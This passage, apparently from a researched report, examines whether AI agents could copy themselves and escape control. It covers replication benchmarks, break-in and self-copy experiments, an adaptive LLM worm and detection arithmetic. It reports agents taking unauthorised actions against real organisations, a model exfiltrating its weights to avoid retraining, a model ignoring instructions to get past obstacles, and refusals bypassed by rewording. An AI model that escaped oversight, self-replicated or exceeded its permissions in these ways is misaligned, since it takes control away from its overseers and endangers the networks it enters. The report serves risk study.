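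The European Union's AI Act might apply. In October the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. The decision may slip into January, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

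Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that its research exemption applies to such tests. The exemption covers research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it was running a laboratory test on a research model it never meant to release. The Commission could reply that the test was no longer confined to a laboratory once agents ran code on another company's servers, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is a commercial product.

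The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, a few weeks after the breach. If the companies win the argument about research, the Act would do little to regulate tests of unreleased models, which developers often run with safeguards switched off.

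## Could an agent copy itself and keep running? The replication tests

The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran commands on another company's servers, but the models behind them stayed on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could switch them off. An agent that installed a copy of itself somewhere else would be harder to stop. Researchers call this copying self-replication, and it is the central step in an argument that an agent controlling one computer could go on to cause a catastrophe.

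### Six steps, and one that usually goes unstated

1. The agent gains access to many accounts and machines. Agents have done this outside the laboratory, as in the July intrusions. In a single AISI test, agents also took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.
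2. It writes the tools it lacks. OpenClaw agents do this in everyday use, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did it in tests.
3. It gets money and computing power. Researchers have tested only parts of this step, with mixed results. Agents have stolen computing power in a laboratory, but they are bad at earning a living. Given $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible, Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing in any of four runs, as Wiblin (2026) recounts.
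4. It installs working copies of itself on other machines. Two laboratory studies from 2026 demonstrated this, on machines with deliberate weaknesses.
5. The copies survive attempts to shut them down. This is mostly an inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that only certain laboratory tests had shown abilities of this kind. Ouroboros did run for 161 days, but its operators paid the bills and kept a stop command.
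6. The copies improve themselves. Tests support this for harness code, within the limits of a fixed model. Going further would take original AI research. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. It handled the engineering, but the papers' human authors rejected both of its attempts.

An agent that completed all six steps would still have to do enormous harm to cause a catastrophe, and *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that some systems might spread widely while remaining far from capable of that. The argument therefore needs a seventh step, which is also an inference.

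METR argued in November 2024 that no decisive barrier would stop AI agents from copying themselves on a large scale. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it expected that they could raise money through scams and obtain computing power without a legal identity. At the time there was little direct evidence either way.

### RepliBench: the parts, one at a time

AISI released RepliBench, the first systematic replication test, in April 2025. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power and the money for it, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. In one task the agent has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it has to buy computing time from a cloud provider. The tasks are simplified versions of what an agent would have to do in the real world.

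The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 50% requires a success rate of only

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%

per attempt. That is a reasonable way to score a task that the agent can quietly retry, such as installing software on a rented server. It is too generous for an identity check, because a bank that has seen nine bad applications will probably look hard at the tenth.

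AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks results on 11 of the tasks over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves and keeping access. AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

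The good scores for obtaining money seem to conflict with Opus 4.7's failure to earn any. The results probably differ because a short task with a clear goal is much easier than running a business for four days.

### From breaking in to a working copy

RepliBench never tested the whole replication process, but Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, published a test of it in May 2026. The agent received the address of a vulnerable server and had to break in, copy over a model's weights and the harness, and start them. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

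| Model running the agent | Runs in which it didn't refuse | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

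Claude Opus 4 could already break into this server every time, but it couldn't then get a large model running there, which is the weakness AISI had found. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 largely overcame this weakness. The best models in December 2026 are several releases newer than Opus 4.6.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Their scores therefore measure skill at installing a model, and only the Qwen agents copied themselves. The percentages leave out refusals, which were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. But the refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the request often got around them.

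The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented machine in Canada. Without human help, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, which then copied itself to one in Finland, and that copy did the same to one in India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

The targets were easy because each had one simple weakness, no defences, suitable chips, and login details stored where an intruder would find them. The agent also knew where to look. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

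As these scores rose, developers gave them less formal weight. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, where it no longer affects releases, and that Anthropic removed it from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

### A worm that chooses its own attacks

A computer worm is a malicious program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The researchers withheld many details, left out features that would hide the worm, and ran it only on an isolated network.

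The worm uses an unmodified open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The model was released in 2025 and fits on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it can set up the model there. Copies of the worm on machines without one send their prompts to a machine that runs the model.

The test network had 33 machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm found an average of 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Guan and colleagues say it took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure appears to be the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited.

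Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, mostly because the model made errors in its code. The worm made up for this by having different copies retry the same machine. It also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this could therefore use a new flaw before most organisations have installed the fix.

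These results are weak evidence of how the worm would perform on a defended network. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers also ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs in the main experiment to save on hardware. They tested separately whether the worm could set up the model on a captured machine, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. People wrote the software that installs each copy because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do this unaided.

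*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably calls the study stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. Ordinary precautions, such as repairing flaws, cancelling stolen passwords and dividing a network into sections, would still block the worm's routes. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of a small network, because the model needed hundreds of reasoning steps for each machine.

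### Copying the harness or copying the weights

Liu and colleagues define self-replication as deploying a complete replica, including the weights, the code and the software needed to run them. It is much easier for an agent to copy only its harness and keep using a company's model over the internet.

*Personality self-replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, gives an example in which Alice tells her OpenClaw agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent rents a server with her account, downloads OpenClaw, copies its personality and memory files to it, and starts the second agent. The post estimates that the files that make such an agent distinctive total about 50 KB, roughly the length of a short story.

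| | Harness that calls a company's model | Harness with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size of what the agent copies | About 50 KB | About 119 GB for Qwen3.5-122B |
| What each copy needs | An ordinary server and access to the company's model | One or more powerful GPUs |
| Who can stop it | The model's provider, the server's host, or whoever handles the payments | Whoever controls each machine |

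The weights are more than two million times larger than the text files, but an agent that has them can run without anyone's permission. If Alice's agent causes trouble, the model's provider can block the account, and every copy that depends on that account will stop working. Guan and colleagues gave their worm no access to commercial models, to show that even perfect controls at those companies wouldn't stop it.

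The provider's control is limited because an agent can switch to another provider or to an open model. This control is most effective while hosted models are much better at long tasks than any model an agent could run itself. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal the weights from the company to take them with it.

Copying also affects step six of the argument. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) points out that a copied weights file is identical to the original, so copying alone can't produce evolution. But agents edit text files, so copies of those would come to differ, and the versions best at spreading would become more common. An agent with open weights and an editable harness would need no provider, and its instructions could still change.

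### Scarce chips

The most capable models need a lot of specialised hardware, and few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. An escaped agent would have to find or rent such servers.

But smaller models are catching up on the relevant skills. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test while running on one data-centre GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 a month for each copy. A criminal group could easily pay that, but an agent with no income would struggle to. *The Closing Window* says that even a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster of chips that no government monitors.

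Chips therefore limit how many copies could run and how capable they could be, more than whether an agent can copy itself. An agent restricted to small models would also face defenders who can use the best models.

### Detection and takedown

An agent that copies itself onto a stolen computer leaves traces, because it 
transfers a very large file and uses a GPU that should be idle. Air and colleagues argue that large transfers and busy GPUs are normal in companies that work with AI. They add that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while organisations typically need ten days to detect an intruder.

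Comparing those two times makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of an agent's time would go on finding the next suitable machine. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states the condition for survival as

*λ*(spawn) > *λ*(takedown),

which means that new copies have to appear faster than people remove old ones. Suppose one attempt in three succeeds, as for Qwen3.6-27B, and a copy lasts ten days on average. If it finds one suitable machine a week, it makes about 0.5 new copies before someone removes it, and the population dies out. If it finds one a day, it makes about 3.3 and the population grows. Cutting the ten days to two would reduce that to about 0.7, so the copies would die out again.

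An alert organisation can cut off agents in two days, since Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents two days after their first commands. But the copies would collect on the machines whose owners monitor them least, and nobody has measured how many vulnerable machines have good GPUs.

### Component tests and whole campaigns

An agent that passes tests of separate steps may still fail at the whole job. If each of six steps independently succeeds 60% of the time, the full sequence succeeds about 5% of the time. A real campaign would also last for weeks. Wiblin explains that the agent would have to maintain its accounts and copies and keep its story consistent throughout, and that a single mistake could lead investigators to the rest.

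METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* supports this objection. METR assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start an unauthorised deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

One failed attempt needn't end a campaign. With a 5% chance each time, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time, though each failure would also alert defenders. Palisade's experiment and the worm study also combined several steps that RepliBench tested separately. AISI's tests of whole network attacks also suggest that models can link steps together. GPT-5.5 completed one such simulation after Claude Mythos Preview had done so, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos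 in cyber attack tests*.

METR itself expected unauthorised deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it planned a second assessment for late 2026. The Hugging Face attack, which came four months after the first assessment ended, showed that agents can keep up a coordinated operation for days, so the objection is weaker than it was in March. But the agents ran on computing power that OpenAI was paying for, and they did not have to survive a serious attempt to remove them.

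### Ability and inclination

Every agent in Palisade's test copied itself because someone told it to. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, even as scores rose. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to cause major harm by escaping and running on its own. It based this more on the model's probable lack of inclination to do so, and on the limited damage it could do, than on monitoring or security.

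Models have tried to copy themselves in artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out what it took to be its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The trials show that a model can behave this way under the right pressure, but not how often such pressure arises.

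An agent might also copy itself without valuing its own survival. Its task might be too big for its computer, or its permissions might be too limited. Anthropic considered it possible, though unlikely, that Mythos Preview would set up an unauthorised deployment to get around limited permissions, since it sometimes got past technical obstacles by ignoring instructions.

The objection is weakest when a person wants the agent to spread. The agent then needs no inclination of its own, and with open weights, the person releasing the worm can also train away the model's refusals. For now this is the more likely route to a self-replicating agent, because it requires only the abilities that the two 2026 studies demonstrated, a poorly defended network, and one person willing to start it.
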